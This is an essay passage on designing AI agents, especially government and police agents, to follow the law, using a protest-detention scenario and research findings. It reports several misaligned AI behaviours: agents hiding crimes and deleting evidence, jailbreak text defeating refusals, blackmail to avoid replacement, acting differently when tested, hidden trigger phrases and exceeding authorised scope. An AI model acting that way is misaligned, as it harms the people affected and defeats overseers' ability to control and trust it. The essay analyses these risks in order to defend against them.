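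An AI henchman could be more dangerous than a human accomplice. It faces no prison sentence, so it has no reason to testify against its principal in exchange for a shorter one. Its owner might be able to erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some people to want AI henchmen, because every legal limit makes an agent less useful to its owner.

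They give priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic rules about injuring others, rather than wanting agents to obey every law perfectly. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. They consider only agents that work on a computer, not robots, but such agents could still apply for warrants, fly a military drone or tell officers whom to detain.

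Arkin's governor needed engineers to translate each rule into code. A law-following agent would read the law in ordinary language, as lawyers do. The article cites results from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, where GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time and language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. This evidence is now old, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and later models are much more capable. Poor recall is also less of a problem for an agent that can look up the statute.

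### Duties without rights

The law imposes duties on people and on organisations such as companies, but not on AI agents, so an AI agent can't currently break it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but needn't have rights.

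Rights and duties do not always go together, since a small child has many rights and few duties. It is rarer to have many duties and few rights. The only historical example O'Keefe and colleagues mention is slavery, which they firmly reject as a model. They justify the new category of AI agents with duties but no rights by pointing out that an agent, unlike a cow, can read a law and adjust its behaviour accordingly. They also recognise that people may be tempted to give agents rights as well once agents become important in society.

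Many offences depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish for a machine. Under one American business offence, for instance, making a false statement to obtain property is a crime only if the person does it knowingly or recklessly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the legal test could instead be whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm, regardless of the agent's state of mind. This seems sensible because the purpose is to stop the agent from making false statements, not to decide whether it deserves blame.

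Engineers may not need to wait for a new legal category. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler option, in which developers could design an agent to follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing, whether or not those rules legally bind the agent. That would provide most of the protection. Legal duties would add a clearer basis for a court to declare an agent's action unlawful, or for a regulator to keep an agent out of government.

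### Why not rely on punishment afterwards?

The threat of prison can deter people from breaking the law, but it can't deter a program. The program's owner can be punished, and O'Keefe and colleagues support making owners and developers liable. But they argue that this isn't enough for governments, because American law gives officials and public bodies extensive immunity from lawsuits.

In one example, a prisoner will permanently lose some of his sight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner can't sue it because the law applies only to a "person". The medical staff are not to blame because the agent deceived them, and in a state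 with strong immunity the prisoner can't sue the government either.

Legislators could close this gap by letting people sue the government for what its AI agents do, which O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. The prisoner would then receive money, but he would still have lost his sight. An agent that refused to forge the note would have prevented the injury.

The law already builds restraints into companies, which are also artificial bodies. States allow people to form companies only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, and directors breach their duties if they intentionally make a company break it. By analogy, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they pass a test of whether they follow the law. An agent would have to pass before the government could use it for surveillance, prosecution, policing or prisons.

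A simpler safeguard would be to keep AI agents out of those jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical because agents could make public services more efficient, rival countries will use them, and officials may need trusted AI systems to monitor other AI systems. These are reasonable arguments for letting agents process tax returns, but they are less persuasive for letting them detain people, because a mistake or an abuse then deprives someone of their liberty.

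### An order to detain peaceful protesters

Suppose an American city's police use an AI agent to assign officers, direct drones and prepare arrest reports. Three hundred people are protesting peacefully outside city hall with a permit. The police chief tells the agent to have them all detained before the mayor gives a speech. The Constitution protects peaceful protest, and police generally need grounds to suspect a particular person of an offence before detaining them.

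| Stage | Obedient agent | Law-following agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the order | Plans how to detain 300 people | Looks for a law that would permit it |
| Examines the facts | Estimates the risk to the chief | Finds a permit, no violence and no grounds to suspect anyone |
| Decides | Sends officers and buses | Refuses and explains why |
| Follows up | Deletes messages that could embarrass the chief | Keeps a record and offers to help keep the road clear |

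The obedient agent would hold back if the detentions seemed likely to harm the chief more than they helped him. But American police officers almost never pay damages themselves, because their employers pay for them. If each of the 300 protesters won $10,000, the city would owe $3 million and the chief might owe nothing. An agent that protected only the chief's interests would have little reason to refuse.

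The chief could try to get around the law-following agent by lying to it. If he claimed that an officer had seen the protesters handing out guns, detaining them might appear lawful. The airsoft example showed that a governor has the same weakness, because it can apply a rule correctly to false facts. The agent could check the claim against its own video and ask which officer had seen the guns.

He could also divide the job among several agents, asking one to list everyone in the square, another to book buses and a third to send officers to an unspecified public order incident. None of these requests is obviously unlawful. The agents could catch this only if they asked the purpose of every task that could contribute to a detention and kept a shared record of the answers.

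The hardest case is one in which the chief can use a real offence as a pretext, such as protesters crossing the road against the light. The US Supreme Court allows police to arrest people for very minor offences. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), it ruled that people generally can't sue over an arrest made in retaliation for their speech if the police had good grounds to believe they had committed an offence. An exception applies if police don't usually arrest others for the same thing. The agent would have the arrest records, so it might be better able than an officer to detect that nobody else had been arrested for jaywalking that year.

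If the agent still refused, the chief could give the order to human officers. That is a limit of the design, but it also makes the refusal fairly safe. The agent leaves the decision to people, who may also refuse, and doesn't arrest the chief or lock him out of the building.

### When the law is unclear

Jaywalking shows why critics think law is too vague for this purpose. An agent that relied entirely on its own interpretation of the law might reach a conclusion no judge would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind the government never come before a court, so an agent may have few rulings on which to base its predictions.

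Kolt and colleagues write that designers must also decide which country's law an agent follows, which areas of law matter, whether to put a law's wording or its purpose first, and how certain the agent's compliance must be. They also note that the law sometimes requires human agents, such as employees, to ask for clarification. An AI agent could do the same with a doubtful order. It should probably require more certainty before doing something irreversible, since police can make an arrest an hour later but can't undo a shooting.

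Vagueness is a much weaker objection when the abuse is blatant. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. No reasonable method of interpretation would make this lawful. Similarly, human soldiers' duty to disobey is clearest when an order is manifestly unlawful. Law-following agents would therefore protect best against blatantly unlawful orders, and less well against orders for which a leader has a plausible excuse.

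### Who decides what is lawful?

The US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the justice department. If AI agents had to accept those interpretations, a president could authorise his own abuses. If they could reject them, a program might overrule an elected official, and the company that trained it would have considerable influence over the result. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should have to accept the president's interpretations.

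If judges have the final word, one judge could change how every agent in the country behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would make it harder to find a friendly judge, although the panel would need to act quickly when people were already in custody.

Agents' judgments would also be less varied than people's. In Moscow, each commander had to decide for himself, whereas a thousand copies of one model would probably all refuse the same order or all obey it. Depending on the model, they could therefore be a stronger barrier than human officers or no barrier at all. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. That would help if an unlawful operation required several different models to cooperate, but if one was enough, an official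 could look for one that would obey.

### Unjust laws

On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the German parliament, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of assembly and many other rights. Police used it to imprison the Nazis' opponents without trial. An AI agent that accepted the decree as valid law would have had no legal reason to refuse orders to imprison them. Someone who controls the legislature and the courts can remove legal protections more gradually.

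One could reply that a ruler would at least have to change the law openly, which would give opponents some warning. Opponents in Germany had almost none, but in a country with independent courts and a divided legislature the process could take months or years. A law-following agent would be most useful during that time. Once the ruler controlled every institution that could block changes to the law, the agent would offer little protection and could help keep the ruler in power, a danger that Bostrom's monitoring system also raised.

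Developers could also train agents to refuse immoral orders. O'Keefe and colleagues are wary of relying on this because developers would be deciding what counts as immoral. In 2024, after Google had tried to make Gemini's images more varied, the model produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Many people concluded that Google's employees were imposing their politics. Laws made by elected legislatures have a better claim to bind everyone, and courts exist to settle disputes about them.

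Neither group claims that the law is enough. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal, and Kolt and colleagues describe following the law as a "lower bound". An enforcement agent could reasonably also have a few prohibitions that no decree could remove, such as a ban on killing people who threaten nobody. Somebody would have to choose these prohibitions, but a short list of acts that nearly everyone condemns would be much less controversial than a company's general moral outlook.

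The case against perfect enforcement applies less to this proposal, because an agent could refuse to break the law without forcing everyone else to obey it.

### Could the police deal with the owners instead?

Another objection is that ordinary enforcement could handle the problem that law-following design is meant to solve. If engineers learn to make an agent do what its owner wants, the state can hold the owner responsible for the agent's crimes. An owner who expects punishment will tell the agent to obey the law. Police could use AI to detect offences, and they could inspect a program more thoroughly than they can inspect a person. On this view, guaranteeing that an agent will follow the law is extremely difficult and adds little to ordinary enforcement.

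The objection also raises the practical problem that a law-following agent could be replaced with one willing to break the law. An employer whose chauffeur refuses to speed can hire one who will, and someone who wants an AI henchman could do the same. The design therefore protects the public only if such people can't easily get an agent that will break the law.

Supporters reply that an agent may be good at hiding what it has done. Its owner would then benefit from not looking closely, and police would have trouble proving that the owner knew about it. AI-enabled police would also need software that could tell whether an agent's action was illegal. If engineers can build that software, they could put it in the agent and prevent the offence.

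How convincing this is depends on who owns the agent. For a private owner, police and lawsuits may well be enough, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan don't insist that private agents follow the law. Enforcement against owners works badly when the owner is the government, since the police chief in the example would have to investigate himself. It works even worse when punishment comes too late, as after a successful coup, because the people who should be punished control the courts.

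### Do current models refuse?

Leading developers already tell their models not to break the law. OpenAI's published rules, for example, prohibit its models from engaging in illegal activity. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, refused 85% to 99% of requests that broke the company's rules, depending on the test, and complied with 71% to 85% of acceptable requests.

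These figures mostly concern what the model would write, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to orders from a police chief. Even a 99% refusal rate may be too low if someone can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A human officer would remember the first 99 requests and might report them. An agent needs a permanent record of refused orders, kept where its principal can't erase it.

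For *AgentHarm*, a paper presented at a 2025 conference, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 malicious tasks, including fraud and cybercrime, and gave models simulated tools to carry them out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused about 85% of the tasks. When the researchers added a standard text designed to defeat its safeguards, it refused only about 17%. Newer models may resist that text better, but a government that controlled its own agents could try many other texts or retrain the model.

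In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions for human and language-model agents that would report dice rolls, with higher reported numbers earning more money. When the instructions called for outright cheating, most of the human agents did not fully comply, while the models usually did. Explicitly forbidding cheating in that task reduced it more than general appeals to ethics did. This is discouraging for enforcement agents, because an official who wants to break the law won't add such a prohibition. The results also may not carry over to enforcement, since lying about dice for a small payment is very different from detaining a crowd.

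An agent may also break a rule because it is under pressure to achieve a result. In a December 2025 study, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Miles Li and colleagues put 12 models through 40 simulated work scenarios. One version of each scenario directly instructed the agent to break a rule, while the other only gave it a performance target that was easier to meet by breaking one. The models' violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%. A police department that judged its agent by the number of arrests would create the same pressure as the second version, even if nobody gave an unlawful order.

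None of these tests directly measures whether a government's AI agent would refuse an unlawful order from a legitimate superior. A useful test could present pairs of orders that differ in one fact, such as whether a protester had thrown a bottle, and count how often the agent obeys unlawful orders and how often it refuses lawful ones. Testers would have to see the agent refuse about 3,000 unlawful orders in a row to be 95% confident that it obeys fewer than one in 1,000 (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994).

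Even then, the agent might behave differently outside the test. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated it was being tested. The scenario was artificial, and the model's statements may not reveal why it acted as it did. But the gap is a serious problem for any law that allows agents into government because they passed a test. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise this concern, and also worry about a hidden phrase that would switch off an agent's legal limits, which an ordinary test would be very unlikely to find. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties.

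### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent that refuses every unlawful order can still act unlawfully without being ordered to. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Reuters story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

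Staying within an authorised scope is usually simpler than obeying the law. A developer can list the files an agent may open or the systems it may use, whereas a police agent would have to judge whether a protest was lawful. Reuters reported that a new model from OpenAI, a leading developer, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, so a police department shouldn't assume that its agent will reliably obey the law. OpenAI's tests reportedly exposed the problem before the public release, which supports O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's demand for testing before deployment.

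Refusal should therefore be one of several barriers. The agent in the protest example shouldn't itself hold the credentials to dispatch officers or launch a drone. A separate system could hold them, release them only after a named officer had approved the particular detention, and cut off the agent if it tried to act without approval. The chief would then need both the agent and the officer to cooperate, and an agent acting without an order would still need the officer's approval.
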